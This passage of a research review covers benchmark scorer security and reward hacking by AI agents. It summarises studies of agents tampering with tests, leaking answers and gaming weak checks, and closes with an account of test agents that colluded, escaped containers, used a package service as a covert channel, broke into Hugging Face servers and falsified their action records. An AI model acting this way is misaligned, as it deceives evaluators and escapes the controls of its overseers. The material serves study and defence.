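On Terminal-Bench, just running the scorer in a separate environment cut the success rate of hinted attacks from 95% to 18%. The hints described ways to alter tools in the agent's container, and the scorer no longer used those tools. Zheng and colleagues compared six isolation mechanisms and likewise found that a separate environment for the scorer removed the most opportunities for tampering.

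But separation barely affected an attacker that had read the scorer's code. Opus 5 still succeeded in 96% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 82% to 90%. These attackers no longer needed access to the scorer's environment. They could submit files on the list that would interfere with the scoring, or they could game the evaluation by exploiting a weak test with files that looked legitimate.

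The contest reduced Opus 5's success rate with the scorer's code to 63%, but the model still beat 72% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Most of the improvement came from restricting what could cross the boundary as well as tightening how the scorer checked it. When the repairing model couldn't change the list of outputs, the rate stayed at 87%. Repeated repairs also helped. Collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then writing one patch, subject to the same checks, left the rate at 83%, although the two methods used different amounts of computing.

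These percentages don't show how common weak scorers are, because the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks were ones that the weaker model could both solve and exploit. They also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of whether each successful attempt was a cheat.

The separated scorer is tamperproof while the agent works, but not necessarily once the agent's program starts running beside it. Everything from the agent's sandbox has to pass through the list, so that check is always invoked, but a loose list can still let through files that take part in scoring. Patching the scorer also works against Anderson's size requirement, since patches tend to add checks and make the scorer longer.

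This study gives the most direct evidence about using weak attackers to prepare for strong ones. The weaker models' repairs reduced the stronger models' success on all three benchmarks. But when the weaker attacker found no more attacks, the software labeled the task "robust". That label was wrong in at least one KernelBench case, where the timer measured only work on the graphics processor and Opus 5 exploited this. A failed attack by a weak model shows only that the scorer resists that model with that number of attempts.

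### Keeping the expected answers away from the agent's code

Moving the scorer doesn't help much if the agent's code runs in the same environment as the answers. Houlamy and colleagues address this with SplitBench, which separates running a test from judging its result.

Suppose the repaired program should print 12 for the input in one of the 40 tests. SplitBench sends only the input into the environment where the program runs. There, a small piece of code called an adapter runs the program and sends back its output, say 13. A trusted component outside that environment holds the expected answer, compares it with the output, and records a failure. Even if the agent's program took over the whole environment, including the adapter, it would not find the expected answer there, and a false message that the test had passed would have no effect.

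A capability system could keep the program from accessing the answer in much the same way. SplitBench also runs each test, or each group that the original benchmark runs together, in a fresh environment, so one can't interfere with the next. If the adapter crashes, takes too long or returns something malformed, the test fails.

The AI agents that converted existing tasks to this design also wrote 429 scripted attacks. The original scorers accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. Houlamy and colleagues admitted a converted task only after it had rejected its attacks, so the 230 are better evidence of the problem with the original scorers than the zero is of SplitBench's security.

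A second test used agents that could read all of the scoring code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. The other 25% passed, though none did so through a flaw in SplitBench itself, and most exploited weak tests in the original tasks. This is roughly what Schneider's results would predict, since a monitor can't judge whether an agent has done its task. The 25% isn't comparable with the 63% for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, because the tasks and attackers were different and the Opus 5 attackers could read any answers written into the scorer's code.

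SplitBench comes closest of these designs to meeting all three of Anderson's requirements. The agent's code never runs in the same environment as the scorer, and all of its results reach the scorer through one narrow format with a size limit. For each task, the scorer needs only two functions, one to prepare the tests and one to judge the results. The trusted computing base is still large because it includes the container software and the host's kernel. Houlamy and colleagues also make an exception for regression tests, which check that old features still work, and a false report of a pass on these tests can still affect the result. The design doesn't suit every task, and they converted 180 of the 202 they tried.

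### Scoring from a signed record

Some tasks have rules about how the agent does the work, and the finished result may not show whether the agent followed them. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) includes a task that requires an agent to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. A scorer that checks only the final state can determine that the new key works, but not whether the agent opened the file.

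Ghosh therefore bases the score on a protected record of the agent's actions:

1. The agent can act only through recorded paths. The harness runs its commands, and a gateway answers its requests to the outside without forwarding them. A filter blocks all other network traffic except to the task's own services.
2. A separate program, the signer, runs on a network that the agent can't reach. It adds a cryptographic signature to the record of each command and request before it takes effect. If the agent opens a forbidden file, the kernel reports this and the signer signs that too. Anyone who later changes an entry invalidates its signature.
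3. At the end, the harness adds the final state of the files and services, and closes the record.
4. A scorer with no network connection checks the signatures and gives a pass or fail for each requirement. The reward is 1 only if every requirement passes. If the record is missing or has a gap, the reward is 0.
5. Before releasing a task, its developer plays scripted solutions through the same harness. Every honest one must score 1 and every cheat must score 0.

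The scorer doesn't search commands for forbidden words, because an agent can get the same result with a differently worded command. It doesn't use the agent's account of its work as evidence, but it does check specific claims in the agent's final report against the record. In another task, for example, the agent has to say whether its last test run passed, and a false answer earns 0 even if the program is correct.

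Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each tried the access-key task eight times. Haiku opened the forbidden file in seven episodes, Sonnet in three and Opus in one, for a total of 11 out of 24. Typically the agent searched the whole project for remaining copies of the old key, and the search opened the forbidden file. Some agents hid that file from the search results, perhaps because they understood "don't open it" as "don't look at what's in it".

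A second version of the task added a paragraph that repeated the rule at the point where agents make this search and said that hiding the results doesn't make the search acceptable. The agents didn't break the rule in any of the 24 episodes. The difference is significant for the three models together and for Haiku alone, but not for Sonnet or Opus.

The drop from 11 violations to 0 shows that clearer instructions worked on this task, though Ghosh can't tell whether the position of the paragraph or its wording made the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether signing prevents violations, because both versions used the same signer and scorer. The evidence for the signed record is that it revealed 11 violations that a scorer looking only at the final state would have missed. In all 11, the agents broke a rule of the task but didn't tamper with the scoring.

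The requirement to reject every scripted cheat tests a scorer only against the cheats on the list. The two distinct public tasks have four honest solutions and 40 cheats in total (a third task is the version with the added paragraph). During development, Ghosh found cheats that earlier versions of the scorers had accepted, including one in which the scorer missed a secret because it was in an altered form. Some honest work had also scored 0. The newly found cheats were added to the list, but a model trained against these scorers might find others.

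The signer is out of the agent's reach, so the signed entries are tamperproof as long as the containers stay isolated. But the program that watches the forbidden files runs inside the agent's own container, where its only protection is that it has an administrator's rights and the agent has an ordinary user's. The system always records commands and ordinary requests, but it doesn't record lookups of internet addresses. It watches only files named in advance, and it can't recognize a secret that the agent has encrypted. The mechanism adds three containers to every episode, and nobody has analyzed it as a whole.

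Most of the mechanism also doesn't prevent violations. Its signer rejects no commands, and an agent that breaks a rule gets a reward of 0 after the episode. That may be enough in training, where the reward determines what the model learns, but it doesn't help if the agent has already read a real secret.

Ghosh has a commercial interest in these results because Cygnux Labs, where Ghosh works, has kept 18 more tasks private and licenses them to companies. The paper reports that Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a scorer would have rewarded in 127 episodes on eight tasks, but only one of the eight is public. Outsiders can check the access-key results because that task, the code and the individual scores are available. Even if the 127 episodes are exactly as described, they show how one strong model behaves on ordinary work, not how well the scorers would withstand a determined attack.

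### Testing the barrier with a planted marker

A soundly designed barrier can still be misconfigured. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested their barrier before every run by planting a secret marker string on the scorer's side.

Their agent edits a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. A program simulates the visitors and counts the signups. It runs in a separate container, on a network with no route to the agent's. Each run begins only if three tests pass. First, the host computer fetches the marker, which proves that the server holding it is working. Then the agent's container tries to fetch the marker from its exact address and must fail. Finally, the harness confirms that the agent can't read the scorer's data through its own file system.

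Without the first test, a broken server would look the same as a working barrier. The harness also searches the agent's output and files for the marker after every round, and stops if the marker appears. The marker never appeared in 21 runs.

Ghosh makes a similar check by trying several network routes from inside the agent's container and confirming that only the permitted services answer. Ghosh also plants marker strings in the tasks, but their purpose is to help people recognize copies of the tasks in training data.

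Testing particular routes can't establish that the system checks every access, because the testers may not have thought of every route. Park and Choi name several possibilities. The scorer reads the website from a shared folder, and the agent might be able to reach the scorer through it. When a second model judges the work, text in the agent's files might influence it. Over a long run, the agent might also work out the scoring rule from the numbers it receives after each round. A search for an exact string would also miss an altered copy.

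No agent, however capable, can use a network route that doesn't exist, so the test at the start should remain informative about stronger agents. The clean search results are weaker evidence because nobody had asked this agent to look for the scorer.

The experiment was a small pilot that compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. The agent said it had improved the website in all 54 rounds of the main task, so a rule that trusted its word accepted every change, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of the rounds. A stronger model that read the files and the changes was more selective, but signups had still not improved in 44% of the rounds it accepted. On a second task, where the files showed whether the work met the requirements, the same judging model accepted no useless changes. The isolated signup counter accepted no useless changes on either task, because it accepted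 only changes that increased the measured result.

Even so, the isolated counter rewarded a change that its designers probably wouldn't have wanted. The agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email addresses, and signups rose. The judging model had rejected this kind of change because it would bring in unverified users. The agent hadn't touched the counter or its data, and the count was correct.

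## Audits of benchmarks and of recorded agent runs

Controlled experiments test a protection on tasks designed for the experiment. Audits examine the benchmarks that developers already use and the recorded runs of agents that attempted them. Reading a benchmark's code can reveal ways to get a false score, but not how often agents use them. Recorded runs show what agents did, but people usually judge only a small selection of them.

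### Flaws in ten published benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks. Their software, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for ways to earn a high score without doing the tasks. It works in three stages:

1. The auditing agent reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where material from the tested agent reaches the scorer.
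2. It checks the code for eight classes of flaw, which Wang and colleagues drew up from past incidents.
3. It writes an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure. The attack may use only the information and actions available to a model under test, and may not change the benchmark beforehand.

The attacks earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack worked on 300 of 903 tasks.

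The eight classes fall into three groups. The last column gives the number of benchmarks in which each flaw directly enabled the attack.

| Group | Flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment | 4 |
| Isolation | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Isolation | The agent has permissions the task doesn't require | 0 |
| Trust in submitted material | The scorer accepts results that the agent could have influenced | 4 |
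| Trust in submitted material | The scorer executes data that the agent controls | 2 |
| Trust in submitted material | A judging model can mistake the agent's text for instructions | 0 |
| Weak tests | The scorer matches text too loosely | 1 |
| Weak tests | The scoring logic skips checks or passes work by default | 1 |

The column adds up to 14 because four benchmarks had two such flaws. Every benchmark had at least one failure of isolation or trust. The two with weak tests, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and WebArena (web browsing), also gave the agent access to reference answers. So a better protection mechanism could have blocked at least one of the flaws BenchJack used on each benchmark.

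This count probably understates the problem of weak tests. BenchJack looked for attacks that worked on as many tasks as possible, and a weak test often affects only its own task. The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified as their example of a shared environment, but in their list of major flaws they classify it under trusting the agent's results.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Most affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, and the flaws were concentrated in four classes: reachable answers, executed data, trusted results and gaps in the scoring logic. The flaws are less certain than the ten attacks, because BenchJack ran the attacks but identified the flaws by reading the code.

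Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show leading models using these attacks in normal runs, and that some attacks might be hard for a model to devise. BenchJack also had access to the scorer's code, which was a large advantage in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

### Which repairs held

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. Almost all of the original attacks stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. Only four of the ten repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The new attacks worked on about 95% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 80% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23% of SWE-bench Pro and 6% of WebArena.

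The best predictor of whether a repair held was the source of the scorer's input. Repairs tended to work when that input came from a user account, process or container other than the agent's. The SWE-bench Pro repair made the workspace read-only during the tests, sent the results to a separate location, cut off the network and interpreted the results on the host machine. The Terminal-Bench repair protected the results on their way to the scorer, but the tests still ran in a container where the agent had administrator rights, so the agent could control the results before they left the container.

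Lists of forbidden items also did badly. The repair to SWE-bench Verified rejected submissions that contained certain kinds of file, and BenchJack achieved the same effect with files that weren't on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults predicts this kind of failure.

Wang and colleagues repeatedly attacked and repaired four benchmarks with sounder designs: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software. After three rounds, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. Benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, where the agent and the scorer share a container, would probably need a redesign before repairs could work this well. A result of zero shows only that BenchJack found no more attacks that worked, and a low hack rate doesn't show that honest solutions still pass.

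Wang and colleagues offer a list of 30 questions that developers can use to check a benchmark by hand. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that gives empty answers. If the agent earns points on any task, the scoring logic has a gap.

### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

A list of past flaws helps auditors find similar ones, but it may miss new kinds. Zheng and colleagues started instead from the path that every score takes. Their system, BenchShield, divides a run into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of its outputs, scoring, collection of the score, and release of logs or feedback. They then define seven conditions:

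| Condition | Requirement | A violation in the 40-test example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected material | The agent reads the hidden tests |
| Authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the scoring | The agent changes a library that the tests call |
| Handoff | Only declared outputs reach the scorer | An undeclared settings file arrives with the repaired program |
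| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted scorer | The harness reads 1.00 from a file the agent wrote |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed results count as failures | The tests crash and the scorer records a pass |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers don't expose protected material or affect later runs | The next attempt starts with the previous attempt's test log |
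| Semantic adequacy | Accepted work does what the benchmark intended | The agent disables the assertion and all the tests pass |

The first six are properties of events that a harness can record, such as a file becoming visible to the agent or crossing into the scorer's environment. The seventh requires judgment, so BenchShield records it as a question for review.

Zheng and colleagues modeled the six stages in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems change step by step. A program called TLC then explored the model's possible states and checked that a safe configuration never breaks any of the first six conditions, and that an honest agent can still finish the task. The second check matters because a system that blocked everything would satisfy all six conditions. For unsafe configurations, TLC produced a sequence of events that leads to a violation.

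These checks establish much less than the seL4 proofs, because TLC checked an abstract description of a harness and not its code. For a real run, BenchShield relies on the operating system and the container software to enforce the controls they report. It also adds about 34,000 lines of code to the harness, well over twice the size of the seL4 kernel, though not all of that code is in the trusted computing base. Zheng and colleagues say the trusted parts should stay small because a bug in them could lead to a bad run being certified.

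### What 456 judged runs contain

Zheng and colleagues drew on more than 31,000 public runs from SkillsBench, ClawsBench (office work with simulated services) and Terminal-Bench 3. They selected runs with complete records, and three people reviewed each one independently. "Hacking" here covers tampering, answer leakage and gaming, including failed attempts.

| Benchmark | Runs judged | Runs with hacking |
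|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 383 | 252 |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 48 |
| ClawsBench | 18 | 14 |
| Total | 456 | 314 |

The overall share, 69%, doesn't show how often agents hack, though Zheng and colleagues present it as confirming the scale of the problem. The judged runs are a small selection and include exploits that testers deliberately elicited. SkillsBench and ClawsBench supplied 31,482 of the original runs, and reviewers confirmed hacking in 62 of them. If none of the others involved hacking, the rate for these two benchmarks would be 0.2%, but nobody judged the others, so the true rate could be much higher.

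The collection is more useful for showing how a hack develops. Agents typically did legitimate work first. The median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. The flaws were usually there from the start, so an audit before the run can find them, but inspecting the agent's first few actions would usually find nothing wrong.

In 110 of the 419 separate episodes, one flaw let the agent in and a different one produced the false score, so fixing either would have stopped the hack. In the two most common combinations, the agent gained control of part of the scoring, and then either the harness took the score from an untrusted source (24 episodes) or the scorer treated a failure as a pass (21).

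### What isolation would have removed

For each episode, Zheng and colleagues worked out which isolation mechanisms, each taken alone, would have made the agent's route impossible. They did this across 178 versions of tasks with at least one hack. The percentages below are shares of the tasks that had a flaw under the given condition.

| Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|
| Run the scorer in a separate environment | Removes 82–95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
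| Hide the scorer's files until scoring | Has most of the same effect on observation |
| Give the agent an ordinary user's rights | Removes about half on observation and authority |
| Make task files read-only | Removes a third on authority; only narrows the routes on handoff and reward provenance |
| Restrict privileged requests to the kernel | Removes 2% |
| Block outgoing network traffic | Removes 2% |

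A separate environment was also the only mechanism that affected release and reset. Using a fresh environment for every attempt and limiting computing resources removed nothing.

The figure for blocking the network is low because agents in this collection mostly used flaws inside their own environment. On other benchmarks, agents have often found answers on the open web. The comparison is also hypothetical, because Zheng and colleagues didn't rerun the agents. An agent that found one route closed might have taken another, so the real reduction in hacking could be smaller.

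In the formal model, a separate environment blocks every route under observation, handoff and reward provenance. The judged runs contain exceptions because the model simplifies. For example, it treats a declared output as a single object, so it can't represent harmful content inside a permitted file. It also treats a mailbox the agent needs for its task as public, even if the mailbox contains answers.

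No mechanism affected failure handling or semantic adequacy. A scorer that counts a crash as a pass will do so wherever it runs. Making failure the default result fixes that, but there is no general fix for a test that doesn't capture the task.

Both Terminal-Bench 3 cases described earlier had an isolated scorer. In the Lean task, the setting in the agent's submission broke the conditions on authority and handoff. In the customer-record task, the agent broke the condition on observation by finding the groupings online, but the submission itself broke none of the first six conditions.

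In a robotics task, the agent had to submit a program that plans a robot's movements, and the scorer checked the plans against a physical model of the robot. When the scorer ran the program, the program altered that model so that almost any plan would pass. The agent had written only to files it was allowed to change, so the forbidden change came from the scorer's side, as with a confused deputy. BenchShield's structural checks found no violation by the agent, but a language model that reviewed the submission did.

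### Hacks that leave the tests alone

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how often agents hack without touching the tests. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents could read and edit most of the tests and the script that ran them, so tampering was easy. The researchers withheld up to ten tests for each problem.

They distinguish changes to the tests from two ways of leaving them intact. A hard-coded solution contains or looks up the answers to particular tests. A heuristic solution uses a shortcut that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. These are the results for three commercial agents on the 145 problems with sound tests:

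| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Gemini also deleted test files in 3.4% of runs, but only after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

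Apart from those deletions, the agents left the tests intact in 35 of the 36 cases of hacking or heuristics. But most of the 35 come from Claude, which wrote 30 of the heuristic solutions, and 24 of those failed even the tests it could see. Gabor and colleagues don't count heuristics as reward hacking, since a partial solution may be an agent's best effort.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Hard-coding was far more common on these problems. Codex did it on four of the nine, Claude on three and Gemini on two. On some, a program without hard-coded answers had almost no chance of passing, so better tests would reduce the incentive for gaming as well as the opportunity.

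Hidden tests were only a partial defense. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions, all written by Claude, passed both the visible and hidden tests.

Gabor and colleagues later tested more models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the same harness. Overall, hacking rates showed no significant trend over time, though they fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. This may only be because the newer models found these problems easy, since Thaman observed that models took more shortcuts on harder tasks.

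### Telling honest runs from hacked ones

If a benchmark has a flaw that nobody can remove, its operators can still try to identify the runs that exploited it. BenchShield does this with records from the harness, such as which files entered the scorer's environment and where the final score came from. It gives each run one of four verdicts: no problem found, a flaw that the agent didn't exploit, a violation by the agent, or inconclusive.

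Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs. The hacked runs replayed known exploits, and the honest ones followed or drew on the reference solutions.

| Kind of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no flaw available | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, flaw available | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Hacked | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 96% of the runs where it reached a verdict, or 84% of all runs. It never gave a hacked run a clean verdict. In its two errors on hacked runs, it found the flaw but missed the agent's use of it.

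For comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the record of the agent's actions and the result, and it was right 36% of the time. They conclude that such a record doesn't contain enough information. But if missing information were the only problem, the model would be guessing, and guessing between two labels should be right about half the time on a balanced sample. The much lower score suggests that the model and the human reviewers also disagreed about what counts as hacking. The sample was small and came from a separate test, so the gap between 96% and 36% doesn't reliably measure how much the harness's records add.

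Language models have done much better as judges elsewhere. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 read each problem and the agent's final program. On problems with sound tests, it caught every confirmed hack and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. This task was easier because contest programs are short and hard-coded answers are visible in them. The study had only 12 confirmed cases for comparing judges, and Gabor and colleagues couldn't review every solution the judges passed.

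BenchShield can also scan a task for flaws before any agent attempts it. On Terminal-Bench 3, five scans together found every link in 77% of the known chains of flaws, while BenchJack did so for 23%. The comparison favors BenchShield because Zheng and colleagues described the chains in their own categories, translated BenchJack's findings into them and switched off BenchJack's attack stage. The percentages also don't count false alarms. A scan of task files can't find flaws outside them. In one SkillsBench run, the agent used the sandbox's management service to write to a protected folder, though the scorer rejected the result. No file in the task mentions that service, so the task's developers could not have found the problem by auditing their own work.

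### Cheating in government evaluations

CAISI's records come closer to showing how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because its staff had run these evaluations for other purposes and searched the logs afterwards. CAISI gave three language models each log to review, along with the intended solution, the score and examples of what to look for, and counted a detection if their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

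Hamin and Edelman report these shares of logs in which cheating led to a successful result:

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on vulnerable software, CAISI's own version) | Crashed the target without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

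All of these are answer leakage or gaming. Agents also tried to tamper with the SWE-bench tests, and CAISI recorded eight such cases for o4-mini alone, but restoring the tests before scoring defeated every attempt. Restoring the tests did not stop agents from passing the original tests with an incorrect fix.

Hamin and Edelman call the percentages lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. The percentages are also averages across models with different rates. o4-mini accounted for all five cases of gaming on SWE-bench Verified, which is 1% of its 498 tasks, while the other four models had none. On CVE-Bench, several models used the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so the 4.8% depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark included. CAISI also warns that the models and numbers of attempts in the logs vary between benchmarks. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

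Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tried to guess at least one Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and no guess was right. The UK's AISI counted attempts to cheat in its own cybersecurity tests in 2026 and found them in every model it examined. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure isn't comparable to CAISI's, which counts only successes. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of attempts, and suspects that training methods matter more.

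How often models cheat also depends heavily on the task. NIST mentions an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to pass honestly, and some leading models then cheated in most cases. A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists the changes that followed. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. The logs showed agents had mostly used the internet to install software, and on cybersecurity tasks they had also consulted documentation. CAISI therefore still lets agents install packages and visit approved sites in its cybersecurity evaluations.

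CAISI also rewrote its instructions, because some of the cheating, such as searching for Cybench answers, had broken no stated rule. One CVE-Bench rule had been too strict, forbidding agents from looking up information that a human researcher would normally use. The new instructions allow agents to download the target's source code, but say that an attempt fails if it crashes the target without using the intended vulnerability. The instructions can't enforce that rule, so CAISI recommends checking the logs for violations. The models that review the logs also raised fewer false alarms once the rules were clearer.

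## Incident reports from evaluations that agents broke out of

The cheating in these audits mostly took place inside one agent's own environment. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to fool a scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many benchmarks, while looking for information about the scorer.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

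### Why the agents went after the scorer

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a target program. An agent that succeeds obtains a secret string called a flag and submits it as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it ran them without the filters it uses in its products to block dangerous requests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

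Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information about the benchmark. This answer leakage would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer only checked whether the flag was correct.

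The agents didn't know that. They had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect a second check, in which a model would read the record of each agent's actions to see whether the agent had used the intended vulnerability. They also assumed that an agent would fail this check if its record already contained the calculated flag, whatever it did later. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never implemented. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

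The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on July 21, that the agents had been looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, which private records of other attempts might contain. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records, and labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

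The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### How far the tampering got

The agents tried to tamper with three things: the target program, the record of their actions and the scoring process itself.

The agents built altered versions of many target programs that an agent could exploit in the intended way. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had placed an altered program in its package service under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's systems had then restarted a target, they might have loaded the altered program, but OpenAI found no evidence that they loaded it. Some agents agreed to bring down their own targets to force a restart, although they would almost certainly fail their tasks if this didn't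 work.

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally can't observe the scoring. But some agents left programs running that could report to the other agents once scoring began. One report contained the beginning of the command that started the scorer, so at least part of the scoring must have happened where an agent's programs were still active. Scorer separation is meant to prevent this.

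The agents were most successful at tampering with the record of their actions. They broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, where they could reach part of the software that carried out their tool calls and reported the results. At first they could only add false text to a result. By July 11 they could run one command while the record showed another.

Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators received records chosen because the agents had used the message board or shown other signs of involvement, so the 7% is not a rate for OpenAI's agents in general.

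OpenAI's account seems to conflict with this finding. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool calls, but that none of them affected the logs its scorers and monitors read. It may be referring to separate logs or to different attempts, but the records it gave the investigators did contain false results.

### The boundaries that failed

OpenAI's network controls refused the connection when an agent tried to reach the internet directly. But agents need to install software for many tasks, so OpenAI had also given them access to an internal package service that could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws to make the service send requests for them. The system therefore failed Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, because the network controls didn't check the path through the package service. The service was also a confused deputy like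 Hardy's compiler, since it used its own network access on behalf of programs that had none.

The agents also used the same package service as a message board. Permission to install a package was enough to leave a note that other agents could find, which made the service a covert channel. In a capability system, every agent's list of references would have included the package service, and the service's list would have included the internet. An operator could have seen from these lists that the agents' isolation depended entirely on the package service, even without knowing about any of its flaws.

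Shared credentials made the problem worse. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research jobs logged in to the package service with the same credential, and agents used that credential to build an earlier message board without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new jobs, but the rebuilt service still let agents write to it without logging in, so it couldn't tell them apart.

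Two components failed the requirement to be tamperproof. Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on June 26, and again on July 13 through a different flaw. As administrators, they could change the permissions that were supposed to restrict them. Agents that had escaped their containers could also reach the software that reported tool calls, so they could change what went into the record of their actions.

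Anderson's third requirement calls for complete analysis, but nobody could have analyzed the package service completely, because it is a full commercial product. It was part of the trusted computing base whether or not anyone thought of it as security software. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the tests missed several flaws that the agents found, so Anderson's objection to relying on attack teams applies here too.

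### What held, and for how long

Wijk and colleagues saw no general way past the scorer up to July 13, the end of the period they covered. This is weak evidence that the scorer was secure, because the agents were trying to satisfy a stricter scorer than the real one, which would have accepted the flag they had calculated on the first night.

The records the harness kept outside the containers are a better example of a boundary that held. Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their containers, but the investigators found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier entry in the harness's records. In the terms of the policy for the 40 tests, the agents did gain some control over what the harness appended. They could falsify later entries, but the steps they took to set this up stayed visible.

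Even this record had gaps, because containers sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the record and from the agent's memory. The investigators estimate that this erased 3–4% of the activity of agents using the message board. Agents tried to trigger restarts on purpose, partly to remove evidence, but the investigators saw no sign that they succeeded. The investigators found weak evidence that agents' experiments with tool calls had accidentally caused a few restarts.

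OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. The agents' most serious attack on OpenAI's own systems came afterwards, on July 19, when they used the publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine and then gained administrator access to a research cluster. The same day, according to OpenAI, an agent took control of the connections to the target in a live ExploitGym task. In its timeline, OpenAI lists a flag captured 34 minutes later and describes it as a solution to the intended challenge. But an agent controlled part of the challenge by then, so the flag is doubtful evidence of an honest solution. The finding that nobody got past the scorer doesn't cover July 19.

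Wijk and colleagues state several other limits:

- Their data probably included a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board. Agents also communicated in other places, though much less.
- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough access to delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much, but can't rule it out.
- A sufficiently successful alteration might leave no trace. The investigators doubt that any occurred, because they would expect to have seen cases between the small tests and a perfect forgery.
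- The records were so long that AI agents did most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

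### Early warnings and OpenAI's response

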